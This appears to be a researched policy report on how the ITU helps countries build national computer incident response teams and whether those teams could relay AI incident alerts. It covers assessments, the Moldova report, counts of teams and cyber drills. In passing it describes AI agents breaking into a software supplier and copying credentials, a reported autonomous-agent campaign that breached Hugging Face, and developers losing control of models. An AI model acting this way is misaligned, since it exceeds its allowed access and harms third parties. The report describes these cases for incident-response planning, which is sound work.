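# ITU support for national computer incident response teams, and whether they could relay AI incident alerts

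## What is a national CIRT, and what would an AI alert relay ask of it?

A national computer incident response team (CIRT) receives reports of computer security incidents, such as cyberattacks, and coordinates the response for its country. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications and digital technology, helps countries set up these teams and trains their staff. It is an open question whether the same contacts could also be used to send warnings about dangerous AI systems, especially to states that have little ability to detect the danger themselves. The ITU does not run such a service today.

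### What a national CIRT does

Computer incident response teams go by several names. The ITU calls them CIRTs. The oldest name is CERT (computer emergency response team), a trademark of Carnegie Mellon University. Anyone may use CSIRT (computer security incident response team), which is the most common name.

The first teams were formed after the Internet Worm of 1988, one of the earliest incidents to spread across the network at scale. *Getting started with a national CSIRT* (Duijnhoven, Poppink and colleagues, 2021), a guide for governments, describes what followed. FIRST, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, was set up in 1990 to help the new teams work together. Early government teams looked after government networks only. Around 2005 governments began to see that this was not enough, and the cyberattacks on Estonia in 2007 and Georgia in 2008 showed the need for a coordinated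 national response.

States have never agreed on a definition of a national team, according to *Strengthening National CSIRT Cooperation*, a brief from the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (Dominioni and Hinkel, 2025). But they share an understanding of it as a team, usually a public body, that the government formally designates as the central point for coordinating incident response. Slides by Palacios (2025) list a ministry, the regulator and national defence among the places it can sit. Colombia's team reports to the Ministry of National Defence, while Chile's belongs to the National Cybersecurity Agency. Palacios thinks a team placed higher in the state gets better results because it has more power to react and coordinate.

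A CIRT's constituency is the organisations and networks it is meant to serve, and even a national team may not serve the whole country. Tunisia's team treats the whole country as its constituency. New Zealand had one team for government and critical infrastructure and another for small businesses and the public when Duijnhoven and colleagues wrote. Many teams cover only government bodies and the operators of essential services. A team's coverage matters a good deal for a relay because the team can forward an urgent message quickly only to people whose contact details it already has.

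Incident response usually starts with a report from a bank, an internet provider or a foreign team. Staff triage the report by checking whether it is credible and how urgent it is. They warn others who may have the same weakness, help the affected parties exchange information and coordinate who does what. Whether they also help repair the victim's systems depends on their mandate. Duijnhoven and colleagues put this incident response work at about 20% of a national team's activities; the rest is prevention, detection, information sharing and outreach.

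### The ITU

The ITU has 194 member states. It coordinates radio frequencies and satellite orbits, sets technical standards and promotes digital development, according to Business News This Week's *ITU Plenipotentiary Conference opens in Doha to tackle key global technology challenges* (2026). It has three sectors (radiocommunication, standardization and development), each with its own bureau and an elected director. The Telecommunication Development Bureau (BDT) runs the ITU's CIRT assessments, projects and drills. In November 2026, member states elected Nele Leosk to head it, according to Business News This Week's *ITU elects members of ITU Council and Radio Regulations Board* (2026). The ITU's web page *National CIRT* describes a national team as a "national focus point" for coordinating the response to cyberattacks, and counts 143 of them worldwide.

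The ITU already works on AI, but mostly to help countries use it. A 2026 paper for the ITU Council groups this work under three headings: solutions and knowledge, skills and capacity, and standards and policy. The Plenipotentiary Conference, the ITU's highest decision-making body, agreed a set of priorities at its meeting that ended on 27 November 2026. The list in IT-Online's *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* (2026) includes AI standards, AI skills for developing countries, and emergency systems "for all hazards". The list doesn't include CIRTs or alerts about AI incidents.

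### Judging, relaying and acting

An AI incident notice is a message telling a government that an AI system has caused, or may soon cause, serious harm that could reach its territory. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy*, quote the two best-known official definitions of an AI incident, both of which cover only harm that has already happened. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, counts any event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. The European Union's AI Act sets a higher bar for a "serious incident". For example, a disruption of critical infrastructure has to be both serious and irreversible. A warning is most useful before the harm happens,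 so a notice must also cover harm that an AI system may soon cause.

Someone must judge the incident, someone must carry the notice, and someone must act on it. These jobs call for different people.

Judging means deciding whether an event is serious enough to tell other countries about. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) sets out a procedure for this, with eight criteria that an assessor works through in order. The assessor first checks whether an AI system contributed to the event and whether existing law puts it out of scope, as with some military uses. Next, the assessor checks for triggers that justify escalation before anyone has been harmed: a model giving help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the theft of a model's weights (the trained parameters needed to run it), or the developer losing control of the system. The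 remaining criteria cover repeated patterns, the kind and severity of harm, spread across borders, irreversible damage and near misses. The assessor then reaches one of three verdicts: escalate, if the incident needs international coordination; alert, if other states need information or help; or discard.

Gomez and colleagues then ran ten documented incidents through the procedure. It classified five as escalate, two as alert and three as discard, including an alleged plot to use ricin. They found the procedure reliable where one severe event had a clear AI cause, and less reliable for harms that build up slowly across many users. With only ten cases, all selected by the team, we can't tell how often the procedure would err in practice. But the cases show that judging an incident requires a lot of information, and much of it is in the developer's records, which a CIRT with a handful of staff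 could not reconstruct.

Relaying requires much less. A relay passes a notice from its originator to national contacts, and from them to those who can act, without judging the incident itself. The CIRT would still do triage by working out who in the country needs the message and how fast, but it would not have to decide whether the developer's account of its own model was right. However, a relay inherits every mistake the originator makes. If the originator wrongly discards an incident, no notice enters the system, and if it raises a false alarm, every CIRT on the list passes it along.

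Acting means responding to the danger, for example by cutting off a compromised account, patching a server or warning hospitals. Sometimes the CIRT can do this itself, but more often a company, a regulator or a ministry has the power to do it.

### The relay in five steps

Suppose a developer discovers that one of its AI agents broke into a software supplier during a test and copied the login details of the supplier's customers. One of those customers is the port authority of a small island state.

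1. The originator, meaning the developer, government or institute that first learns of the incident, writes the notice. Here it is the developer.
2. A central sender receives the notice, confirms that it really comes from the developer, and sends it to the national CIRTs concerned. The ITU is one candidate for this role, but nobody has given it the job.
3. The national CIRT receives the notice. A responsible person reads it and sends back an acknowledgement, a reply showing exactly that.
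4. The CIRT passes the notice to a domestic recipient, in this case the port authority's head of IT.
5. The recipient acts, by cancelling the stolen logins and checking whether anyone has used them.

Steps 3 and 4 are close to what national teams do already. Dominioni and Hinkel list the teams' tasks as including early warnings and serving as the official point of contact for foreign teams. The main attraction of using these teams to relay AI alerts is that the contact point already exists and is staffed.

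The first of at least three reasons for caution is that a notice can fail at any step of the relay. Once the originator has written the notice, four steps remain. If each works nine times in ten, independently of the others, only about two notices in three end in action (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 is about 0.66). Those odds are made up for illustration, but any chain of this kind is less reliable than its average step. Acknowledgements help because the sender can see where a notice got stuck while there is still time to phone.

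Speed also matters. The security company CrowdStrike found that in 2025 criminal intruders took 29 minutes on average to get from the first machine they had compromised to a second, and 27 seconds in the fastest case. The figures appear in a report by the Digital Cooperation Organisation, an intergovernmental body, which Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus urged to strengthen cyber defences as AI threats accelerate* (2026) summarises. A message that passes through several people's inboxes will not arrive that quickly. But the same report describes a campaign in July 2026 that autonomous agents operated by OpenAI carried on for four and a half days, and that included breaking into Hugging Face, the largest public repository of open-source AI models. In a campaign that long, a warning could still reach the next possible victim in time.

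The third reason is that some AI incidents concern organisations outside a CIRT's constituency. The port case is easy because it is a cyber incident that happens to involve an AI. But a notice that a chatbot has helped someone towards a biological weapon would need to reach the police and the health ministry, and a CIRT that serves government networks and power companies may have no contact in either who could receive it.

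### Why low-capacity states are the test case

A low-capacity state lacks the staff, law or equipment to detect and handle a serious digital incident alone. Many are least developed countries or small island states. They are the natural test case for a relay because they host few AI developers or institutes that evaluate AI models, so news of a dangerous system will nearly always come from abroad.

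The evidence for that premise is indirect but consistent. Agarwal and Nene note that the public databases of AI incidents lean heavily towards North America and Europe and contain very little from developing regions. At a UN side event in 2026, a speaker said that the vast majority of states might have felt left aside in recent debates on AI and cybersecurity, and that the main challenge was capacity. Warnings follow a similar pattern. Nairametrics' *Five Eyes alliance warn AI is rapidly accelerating global cyber threats* (2026) reported that in June 2026 the intelligence agencies of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand jointly warned that advanced AI would transform hacking within months. The press can pass on general advice of that sort, but not a notice about stolen logins at one particular port.

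Small states also have less to fall back on. Kiribati told a UN meeting that damage to its submarine cable would cut off its services rather than just degrade them, and that cyber threats do the most harm where technical staff are scarcest. Kiribati does have a national team, which it set up under a 2023 law.

A warning alone may change little, though. When ransomware struck Costa Rica in 2022, the country had a national strategy, a responsible ministry and a response team, and auditors had already singled out the ministry that later failed. According to the Digital Cooperation Organisation's report, the country did not have enough money, an operational plan or a reporting duty it could enforce. The response across ten institutions cost roughly 14 times what they had together spent on cybersecurity the year before. So a relay's last two steps are most likely to fail in the states that would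 gain most from it.

### Has anyone proposed this?

We found one proposal that links the ITU's work on CIRTs to AI incidents, and no sign that anyone has adopted it. It comes from Agarwal, of India's Department of Telecommunications, and Nene, of India's Defence Institute of Advanced Technology. In the last of their eight recommendations, they note that ITU resolutions already support CIRTs for cybersecurity and say this mandate "could be extended to cover AI incidents beyond cybersecurity risks".

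The suggestion is brief and does not specify a sender or a form of message. The paper focuses more on collecting data so that telecoms companies can learn from failures than on urgent warning. For AI incidents in India's own telecoms networks, Agarwal and Nene would give the central role to the telecoms regulator or a telecoms engineering centre, not to CERT-In, the national CIRT.

Chatham House, the London policy institute, recommends that in an AI crisis, governments use the established contacts, regular meetings and monitoring tools of existing technical networks, alongside emergency back-channels between decision-makers. The world's CIRTs seem to qualify as such a network, but this is an inference from Chatham House's general advice.

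Most other proposals would build on different foundations:

- An article in Just Security calls for a standing rapid response network among national AI safety institutes. A state without an institute would need some other way in.
- Karson and Koh, in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, make recommendations for a line between two governments.
- In an open letter, 350 scientists from 31 countries ask for an international body to which companies would report cases of AI systems breaking containment, as UA.News' *350 scientists call for international AI safety body* relates. The information would be public, which helps anyone who thinks to look.
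- *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda that ranks the sharing of incident information second in importance, considers an AI-specific sharing centre, forums run by governments and consortia run by industry.

Some national teams have started to issue their own warnings about AI. On 26 April 2026, CERT-In issued a high-severity advisory on cyberattacks that use frontier AI, according to Mondaq's *Frontier AI Risk Defence*. The advisory gives organisations, small businesses and individual users general advice on preparing for such attacks. A national team relaying an AI incident notice would instead have to warn about one particular system, at short notice and on somebody else's authority.

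## How does the ITU help a country set up a national CIRT?

Relaying AI incident alerts to a country requires a working national CIRT there. The ITU has assessed whether more than 80 countries could run one, but it lists only 14 where it has built one. Its Telecommunication Development Bureau (BDT) runs this work in four phases, set out in the ITU's CIRT framework (ITU, 2021): assessment, design, establishment and enhancement. Each phase has its own entry conditions, so a government can stop after any phase, and most seem to have stopped after the first.

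### The four phases

An assessment starts when a government asks for one. The agency that would be in charge has to confirm that it wants a national team and is preparing a mandate for it. ITU experts send out a questionnaire, review public information about the country's cybersecurity, and then hold a workshop in the country. They invite one or two people each from ministries, parliament, the courts, regulators, the armed forces, the police, the central bank, water and energy companies, internet providers and universities. The experts interview these people and teach them the basics of what a national CIRT does. Within three months of the visit, the ITU delivers a report on the state of the country's cybersecurity, how the country could set up a team, what that would require and how it might pay for it.

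Many of the people at that workshop would have to act on an AI incident notice. But they attend to describe the country's readiness, and nobody signs them up to receive any notices.

The design phase begins once the government has signed a project document and a cooperation agreement and has transferred the money to the ITU. Experts write a design document through remote consultations and a five-day visit. It covers the team's place in government, its authority, services, procedures, premises, network, job profiles and training. It also defines the constituency and how the team will communicate with it. In this phase, the government therefore decides who will hear from its CIRT, which determines whom a relay of AI incident alerts could reach.

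The ITU won't start the establishment phase until the country has provided staff, premises and equipment. It recommends a modest setup of two firewalls, at least two servers, a backup server, network switches and ordinary laptops or workstations. Local technicians install the hardware. ITU experts then set up the software remotely, including a system for tracking incidents, a helpdesk, a website and a mailing list. They train the staff, hand over the manuals and written procedures, and answer questions for six months after launch. The team then has the tools to relay AI incident alerts within the country, since it can log an incoming alert and send it to a list of contacts.

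Enhancement adds services to a team that is already operating. The ITU's two standard offers are digital forensics and a network of honeypots, which are decoy machines that attract attackers so the team can study them. The ITU also develops other services on request, such as monitoring government networks or automating the publication of alerts. Enhancement also includes the six months of support.

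### Who pays, and what can go wrong

According to the ITU, governments pay for most CIRT projects themselves, with occasional help from outside donors. The ITU's *National CIRT Establishment*, a 2011 template for project agreements that leaves the sums blank, requires the country to contribute cash, a site, hardware, basic software and at least three officials. The country also commits to keeping the team running after the project ends. The ITU manages the project and adds a charge of 7.5% to the cash contribution. The template schedules the project from August 2011 to the first quarter of 2012, so the ITU expected to build a team in about eight months at most.

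The annex to the 2021 framework lists two main risks, which are that local events may delay the work and that the country may not recruit staff in time for the training. The ITU tries to prevent delays by getting the government's commitment early, and late recruitment by having the government commit to hiring suitable people before training begins. If the government breaks either commitment, the ITU can do little except stop work.

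The annex does not cover what might go wrong after the handover, such as the budget running out or newly trained analysts leaving for better-paid jobs. In the 2011 agreement, the ITU dealt with these risks by having the country guarantee the team's sustainability, a guarantee that low-capacity states would find hardest to honour.

### What the ITU found in Moldova

The ITU's *Assessment Report of Moldova National Computer Incident Response Team (CIRT-MD)* (2022) is a full example of what a government gets from the first phase. Moldova's deputy prime minister for digitalization and the state's IT security service asked for the assessment. The ITU held every session online instead of holding the in-country workshop that its framework describes. Where officials could not supply information, the assessors made assumptions they considered reasonable. They also treated an exchange rate from 20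 December 2021 as current, so some of the drafting was about a year old when the ITU released the report in December 2022.

Moldova already had a military CERT and a government CERT, which took incident reports from public bodies. It ranked 63rd in the 2020 edition of the Global Cybersecurity Index, the ITU's measure of how committed countries are to cybersecurity. But no team was responsible for the whole country.

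Moldova had no law that defined its critical infrastructure and set out how to protect it. Officials had drafted one in 2019 but never finished it. The government also had no agreed list of essential information systems, and its contact with the companies running critical services was ad hoc.

For banks, power companies and most others, the assessors also found no general duty to report incidents and no authority with a mandate to handle reports. They wrote that no regulations required anyone to report incidents, which is a little too broad, because elsewhere they describe a 2017 amendment to the telecoms law that was meant to make network operators report significant ones.

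The most important finding for relaying alerts is that Moldova had no established process for notifying people of incidents, sharing information about them or escalating them. In 2022, a foreign sender could have written to the government CERT, but its staff would have had to improvise if the warning concerned a private hospital or an electricity company.

The ITU named a lack of technical skills and a lack of organisation at national level as the two main obstacles. Moldova's review of its 2016–2020 cybersecurity programme had already found too few qualified people and too little money.

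Like Palacios, the ITU favoured placing the team high in government, and it recommended that the team report to the prime minister's office. It wanted a law or regulation to give the team a formal mandate, and training for the staff before work began. The team would first serve ministries, agencies, regulators, the police and sectoral CIRTs. The participants identified a much wider constituency that included private companies, universities, the courts, the general public and the whole public sector except the military and intelligence services.

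In its staffing advice, the ITU recommended "a minimum of six people" but listed only five, a manager and four analysts. It wanted four analysts so that work could continue when one was away, and did not claim that they could provide round-the-clock cover. Working 40 hours a week each, they could keep one analyst on duty for only 160 of the week's 168 hours, even with no absences. A notice that arrived at night would wait until morning unless the team had someone on call.

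The report has no cost figures. The ITU left the detailed financial plan to the design phase and suggested that the team might one day charge for some services. A finance ministry would therefore have had to decide whether to proceed without knowing the price. The ITU offered to build the team, but it does not list Moldova among the countries where it has a finished or current project.

The ITU also seems to have reused an older text for parts of the report. The equipment table lists a server for the "CIRT WeBHSite", and Germany's information security office, the BSI, appears as the "BHSI". Someone seems to have replaced "BS" with "BHS", both country codes for the Bahamas, in the older text. Reuse does little harm for topics like firewalls, which are much the same everywhere, but it makes the chapters on staff and equipment weaker evidence about Moldova than the ones on its laws and institutions.

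### An earlier assessment of five countries at once

The ITU's early assessments were less thorough. Afghanistan's Ministry of Communications and IT (2010) reported that ministers from Afghanistan, Bangladesh, Bhutan, the Maldives and Nepal held a three-day forum in the Maldives in August 2010, mainly about digital inclusion. In its country profile of Afghanistan, the ITU lists the same location and dates for that country's CIRT readiness assessment.

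The ITU published all five assessments in one volume, *Readiness Assessment for establishing a National CIRT* (2012), about 17 months after the forum. Each country has one part of a single chapter. The next chapter is a common action plan for setting up basic, then enhanced, then advanced services, with one risk analysis and one financial model. The appendices contain an incident reporting form, a security advisory template and a proposed operating procedure. Moldova, by contrast, received a separate report that reviewed its laws and named the bodies that shared responsibility for cybersecurity.

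In September 2011 the ITU made IMPACT, an international partnership against cyber threats, its "cybersecurity executing arm" and gave it the task of helping member states. Under the 2021 framework, the ITU manages CIRT projects itself and recruits outside experts where it needs them.

None of the five countries is on the ITU's list of places where it has established a team.

### How many teams has the ITU built?

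According to its web page on national CIRTs, the ITU has carried out assessments in more than 80 countries and established or enhanced teams in 17, but a close count changes both figures.

The counts in the regional headings for the assessments add up to 84, but the lists contain 85 names, because the list for Europe and its eastern neighbours has eleven names and its heading gives the number as ten. A few of the 85, such as Anguilla and Bermuda, are territories, not states.

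The ITU reaches 17 by adding 15 countries with established teams to two with enhanced ones. But those two, Kenya and Barbados, are also among the 15, so it has counted them twice. The list of 15 also has only 14 names. The ITU may have counted Cyprus twice, because it set up both a governmental and a national team there. Or it may have left Côte d'Ivoire off the list, since it records a finished project to establish a national CIRT there but no established team. The actual total is therefore 14 or 15 countries.

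Even the 14 differ from one another. The ITU's project in Botswana was for a "communications CIRT", which sounds like a team for one sector. If so, it might not have contacts at hospitals or banks.

So about one in six of the assessed countries has a team that the ITU says it established. The ITU did most of this work early. Its project numbers seem to contain the year each project opened, and if so, 11 of the 14 countries had their first project between 2011 and 2014. The 2021 framework listed the same 14 countries as the web page did in March 2026.

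The number of countries with a national CIRT rose from 109 in 2020 to 132 by 2024, according to the ITU's *Report on the implementation of the Strategic Plan* (2026). Most of those 23 countries must have set up a team another way, unless the ITU's list is badly out of date. The list is at least somewhat out of date, since it omits Kiribati, where the ITU counted the establishment of a national CIRT among its results in a regional progress report.

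In 2025 the ITU carried out eleven assessments, in The Gambia, Guatemala, Honduras, the Maldives, Mali, Mongolia, Nauru, Palau, Suriname, Tajikistan and Zambia. Only Guatemala, Nauru, Palau and Tajikistan were being assessed for the first time, and they bring the number of assessed countries and territories to 89. Some of the eleven were maturity assessments, which examine how well an existing team works. Those in The Gambia and Zambia were presumably of this kind, because the ITU had already set up teams there. The ITU also had six projects under way to set up or develop teams, in the Bahamas, Bermuda, The Gambia, Honduras, Kyrgyzstan and Suriname.

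### From assessment to a working team

The ITU's list of CIRT projects does not include funders, costs or closing dates. BDT had 106 projects of all kinds in 2025, worth 79.7 million Swiss francs in total, an average of about 750,000 each. These included work on connectivity and digital policy, so the average is a poor guide to the cost of a CIRT. The timing is easier to estimate roughly from the project numbers, the framework and the 2025 figures.

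| Country | Project opened (inferred from its number) | Status in 2021 | Status on the web page, March 2026 | Named in the 2025 figures? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barbados | 2013 | Established, with enhancement | Established and enhanced | No |
| The Gambia | 2016 | Established | Established, but the project is still "ongoing" | Yes: assessed again, project under way |
| Burundi | 2012 | In progress | In progress | No |
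| The Bahamas | 2020 | In progress | In progress | Yes: project under way |

Barbados is the success among these countries. The ITU had a team in place there by 2021 and later returned to improve it. The ITU counted The Gambia's team as established by 2021, but in 2025 it assessed the country again and was running a project there. The first team may have declined, or the government may only have wanted a better one.

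Burundi's project seems to have started in 2012 and had not produced an established team nine years later. The web page still lists it as in progress, but Burundi was not one of the six countries with a project under way in 2025. Malawi, whose project apparently dates from 2019, is in the same position. Both projects have probably stalled, though the ITU gives no explanation. Work continues in the Bahamas, but it has taken at least five years, and the ITU once planned to do it in eight months.

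The wait before a project opens can also be long. *PSE National CIRT Assessment*, an entry in Cybil's online directory of projects that help countries with cybersecurity, dates the assessment of Palestine to 2014. The project number suggests that work to build the team began in 2018, and the ITU counted the team as established by 2021.

The ITU handed over each team on the list at some point, but anyone planning a relay would still have to find out whether the team's staff answer messages today.

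### Why most assessments led to no ITU-built team

Some countries get an assessment but no team, probably mainly because they lack money and staff. A government only has to ask for an assessment, but it must pay, hire staff and buy equipment before the ITU will build anything. States without staff or equipment therefore tend to get a report on what they lack, and then can't meet the conditions for the next phase. The Maldives may be an example. The ITU assessed its readiness in 2010 and again in 2025, according to the ITU's *Regional Initiatives for Asia and the Pacific*. Cybil's *Laos National CIRT Assessment* dates Laos's assessment to 2011. Neither country is on the ITU's list of established teams.

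Other countries already had a team or got one with help from elsewhere. The ITU's profile of Afghanistan lists AFCERT, under the government's cybersecurity directorate, as the officially recognised national CIRT. Cybil's *Afghanistan* entry lists a separate project to assess AFCERT and draw up a roadmap for it. A country is not a failure of the ITU programme, or a gap in a relay, merely because someone else built its team.

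Bhutan is the best-documented case of a country that took the ITU's findings and built its team by other means. Its staff told the story in NRD Cyber Security's *National CSIRT in a small country*, an interview on the website of the Lithuanian company that helped to build the team. The ITU had found that no organisation in the government was able to detect, track and limit cyberattacks. (The interview dates that assessment to 2013, which can't be right if it is the one that the ITU had published by January 2012.)

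The Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre at the University of Oxford organised a broader review in Bhutan in 2015, under an agreement with the World Bank. The centre's *Building Cyber-security Capacity in the Kingdom of Bhutan* describes the review as a self-assessment. The review also concluded that Bhutan needed a dedicated cybersecurity body. The country founded its team, BtCIRT, in 2016, with money from the World Bank and technical help from NRD Cyber Security.

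BtCIRT's (2025) conference slides are better evidence that the team lasted than the contractor's account, because a contractor has an obvious interest in presenting its client as a success. The slides give 22 April 2016 as the team's first day of operation and present its incident records for July 2024 to June 2025, which include requests for help in getting inappropriate content taken down from social media. The team's first day came five years and eight months after the ministers' forum in the Maldives.

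Bhutan's ITU assessment seems to have been useful even though no ITU project followed. The staff named it as one of two studies that convinced the country it needed a team. A relay for AI incident alerts could not use the ITU's list of established teams as its contact list, because the list omits Bhutan, Kiribati, Afghanistan and most of the other countries that have a national CIRT.

### What contact remains after the project

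The ITU's firm commitment to a new team is six months of support after launch. In the framework, it also agrees to give advice and assistance when a country requires it, during and after the project. The 2011 agreement was even vaguer about follow-up, stating that the ITU "could" ask each country for feedback to learn lessons for later projects.

In practice, the ITU does return to some teams. It has enhanced those in Kenya and Barbados, and it assesses the maturity of others, including some not on its list. Slides by Okuda, of the ITU, mention maturity assessments in Bhutan and Timor-Leste among its recent work in Asia and the Pacific. The ITU and the teams meet most regularly at cyber drills, and the four regional drills in 2025 drew more than 65 countries.

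Relaying AI incident alerts would need steadier contact than this. The framework does not require a team to tell the ITU when its manager or emergency number changes, and it does not provide for testing whether anyone answers after a project has closed. The ITU probably has current contact details for a team that takes part in a drill every year, but it may have only an old email address for one that received its six months of support a decade ago and has not come to a drill since.

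## What do the ITU's cyber drills practise?

The ITU's cyber drills mainly train national teams to investigate cyberattacks on simulated computer systems. The teams know the dates weeks ahead and work in a conference venue during office hours. The published programmes don't require them to get a warning to a minister or a hospital. Doing well at a drill is therefore weak evidence that a team could relay an AI incident notice, though the ITU could test that fairly cheaply.

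### Five days at a regional drill

The ITU's *Operational framework and guidelines* (2021), a guide for countries that host drills, sets out a standard five-day programme. The first two days are for training, and the third is a conference open to the public. On the last two days, each country's national CIRT forms a team and works through simulated incidents. Officials and companies may join the training, but the ITU reserves the simulations for national CIRT staff from the region.

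In practice the ITU is less strict. The ITU's *Invitation to the 16th Regional Cyberdrill for the Americas* (2026) also opened the simulations in Quito, Ecuador, to cybersecurity officers from other institutions. Police officers took part alongside the CIRTs in the drill at Victoria Falls, Zimbabwe, which lasted four days instead of the standard five.

A country volunteers to host a drill, and the ITU advises settling the date and venue at least 24 weeks ahead. By eight weeks before the drill, participants should know which skills and software they need and have past scenarios to practise on. The ITU's *Invitation to the Inter-Regional CyberDrill for the Africa and Arab States Regions* (2026), sent nine weeks before the Victoria Falls drill, recommended that each country send at least two CIRT members and one senior cybersecurity manager.

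BDT pays for drills from its regular budget and from contributions by partner organisations and companies. The host country provides local staff, internet access, airport transfers, lunches and a welcome reception. The drills are in English unless the host or a co-organiser pays for interpretation.

Participants had to pay for their own travel and hotels at the Quito and Victoria Falls drills, which is hard on low-capacity states. However, according to the Council of Europe's *CyberSouth+ supports partner countries to participate in the 2026 ITU Inter-Regional CyberDrill* (2026), its joint project with the European Union supported partner countries' attendance at Victoria Falls. For the 2025 global drill in Dubai, the ITU offered free travel to a limited number of participants from 140 states.

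### How a scenario works

Partners such as FIRST and INTERPOL write many of the scenarios. A coordinator from the ITU or a partner checks that each scenario fits the aims of the drill. The author must list the skills and software it requires and rate its difficulty. The ITU recommends testing the scenario on people with the same background as the participants, because authors tend to forget what a newcomer doesn't know. The story must be fictitious and must not mention real people, organisations or states.

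A scenario typically takes an hour and a half to two hours, and a two-day drill has four to eight of them. Teams often work on a cyber range, a simulated network they can investigate without harming anyone. The instructor gives them access, explains the task, lets them work and then goes through the answers. The instructor can also give hints to struggling teams, which is good teaching but makes the results harder to compare.

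One of the guide's eight sample scenarios begins when someone defaces the website of a country's Revenue Authority. The authority's technicians reinstall the site from a backup, but a few minutes later it is defaced again. The authority asks the national CIRT to find the cause so that it can stop the attack.

The team gets the site's logs, which record requests from visitors' computers. The ITU gives no model answer, but a team would probably start from the time of the second defacement and look for odd requests just before it, such as an unexpected file upload. It could then trace the same visitor back to the first break-in and identify the weakness. The site was probably defaced again because the backup contained the same weakness as the original, so the technicians reinstalled it along with the pages. The team would then recommend a repair.

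In the port authority example, a CIRT would need these skills to check whether anyone had used the stolen logins. But the Revenue Authority already knows it has a problem and asks for help. In a relay, the CIRT would often have to find and persuade an organisation that has noticed nothing.

The sample scenario on threat intelligence comes closest to this. The CIRT hears of a wave of ransomware attacks, works out which kinds of organisation are at risk and writes advisories they can act on. As the ITU describes it, the exercise doesn't require participants to deliver the advisories or check that anyone has read them.

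The ITU also allows for table-top scenarios, in which a facilitator announces events one at a time and the participants talk through what they would do. Its examples include "a critical vulnerability alert". An organiser could replace that alert with an AI incident notice without changing the format.

### How many countries take part?

The ITU has held more than 58 drills involving more than 160 countries, according to its *CyberDrills* web page. These totals go back to 2011 and include online and single-country drills, so they don't mean that 160 countries have trained recently. The four regional drills in 2025 involved at least 65 countries and seem to have been held in Nassau, San José, Brazzaville and Ulaanbaatar.

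The global drill in Dubai in May 2025 was much larger, but nobody seems to agree on how large:

- The ITU reported more than 260 participants from over 130 countries, or about two people per country.
- In a speech at the event that the ITU published, the head of BDT said that over 140 member states were present.
- Amwal Al Ghad's *Egypt earns top honours at ITU Global CyberDrill 2025* (2025) gave 138 countries.
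- In its results for the year, the ITU mentioned a Guinness World Record for 126 nationalities in a single drill competition.
- GISEC's *Global Cyber Drill*, a page by the trade fair where the drill took place, breaks participation down by continent, and its figures add up to only 91 countries.

Some of these attendance figures may include everyone at the opening conference, and others only the people who did the exercises. The ITU doesn't separately report how many national CIRTs took part in the exercises, which is the number that matters for a relay.

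### The drills of 2026

On 24 February 2026 the ITU (2026) invited member states to a third global drill, in Dubai from 5 to 7 May. Each state could nominate two technical staff for travel support, and the United Arab Emirates would pay for some participants from 180 states. A month later the ITU called the drill off. Zavazava (2026), the director of the ITU's Telecommunication Development Bureau (BDT), cited "circumstances affecting international travel and the organization of large-scale events" in *Update on the ITU Global CyberDrill 2026*.

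The trade fair that was due to host the drill took place in Dubai in September, and the ITU (2026) held a quantum computing event alongside it. But at the end of July, the ITU's calendar still listed the global drill as cancelled, with no new date.

| Drill | Date in 2026 | Did it take place? | AI in the published programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global, Dubai | 5–7 May | No | Opening session on AI-driven cyber risks; scenarios unnamed |
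| Americas, Quito | 1–5 June | Yes | One talk and one panel; scenarios unnamed |
| Africa and Arab states, Victoria Falls | 30 June–3 July | Yes | Part of a talk on digital policy; scenarios unnamed |
| Pacific, Port Moresby | 30–31 July | Unconfirmed | Not known |
| Europe, North Macedonia | December | No sign of it yet | Not known |

The ITU's calendar gives neither a day nor a town for North Macedonia.

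Participants seem to hear about AI in the conference rather than deal with it in the exercises. The ITU's preliminary agenda for Dubai set aside 75 minutes for ministers and senior officials to discuss "AI-Driven Cyber Risks and Governments' Readiness". In Quito, an hour of the first day went to a talk on AI as both threat and defence and a panel on agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks by themselves).

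The 2025 global drill is the most recent for which the ITU named the scenarios. They covered a long-term intrusion by skilled attackers, a search of the dark web after a terrorist cyberattack, a phishing campaign against a financial institution, and ransomware. None of them has AI in its title, and neither do any of the eight sample scenarios from 2021. The invitation to the Victoria Falls drill said it would cover "the most common types of cyberattacks".

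Titles can leave out a lot. The phishing emails may have been AI-written, and a team that traced them would have learned something about AI-assisted crime. But it would not have practised responding to a foreign developer's report of losing control of a model.

New scenarios may come from another ITU project. In November 2026 the ITU and the Dubai Electronic Security Center agreed to develop scenarios for "digital pandemics" and practical ways for civil society to cope with them, as Al Bayan (2026) reported. The signatories spoke of large disruptions and keeping people connected, but they did not announce a role for CIRTs or any scenario about AI. Work with civil society could still help with the last step of relaying an alert, when someone outside the government often has to act.

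### Do the drills rehearse a relay?

The ITU sends drill invitations to its cybersecurity focal points and the heads of national agencies, and the people who register give their names. These are the people who were free to travel, but a relay needs to reach whoever is on duty. If a team never replies, the ITU can't tell whether its address has changed or it just has no travel budget. The drill guide doesn't include a test of emergency numbers, whereas the UN checks the contacts in its own directory.

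The drills do not test unannounced calls or replies outside office hours either. Exercises in the 2025 global drill ran from 09:30 to 16:30, and the ITU listed the hours of that year's African drill as 09:00 to 17:00. Participants in the room are waiting for each task, but at home the same analysts may be asleep or busy with a real incident when a notice arrives.

Ministers attend drills mainly for the speeches. The ITU listed two ministers and the prime minister of the Republic of the Congo for the opening in Brazzaville in 2025, and the exercises started two days later. At the 2025 global drill, ministries and agency heads could attend the first day, but only technical responders could attend the other two, according to the ITU's *Global CyberDrill 2025* page. The responders therefore never had to explain an incident to the officials who would have to decide how to respond.

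The Victoria Falls drill came closer to practising a handover. In a preview of the drill, Moyo (2026) wrote that teams would test detection, containment and "reporting across jurisdictions", and that one panel would discuss how to manage a national cyber crisis. A second preview by Moyo (2026) mentions sessions on which evidence to preserve and how to pass it to investigators. Passing evidence to the police is a domestic handover that some AI incidents would require, but it would not help a CIRT that has to reach the health ministry.

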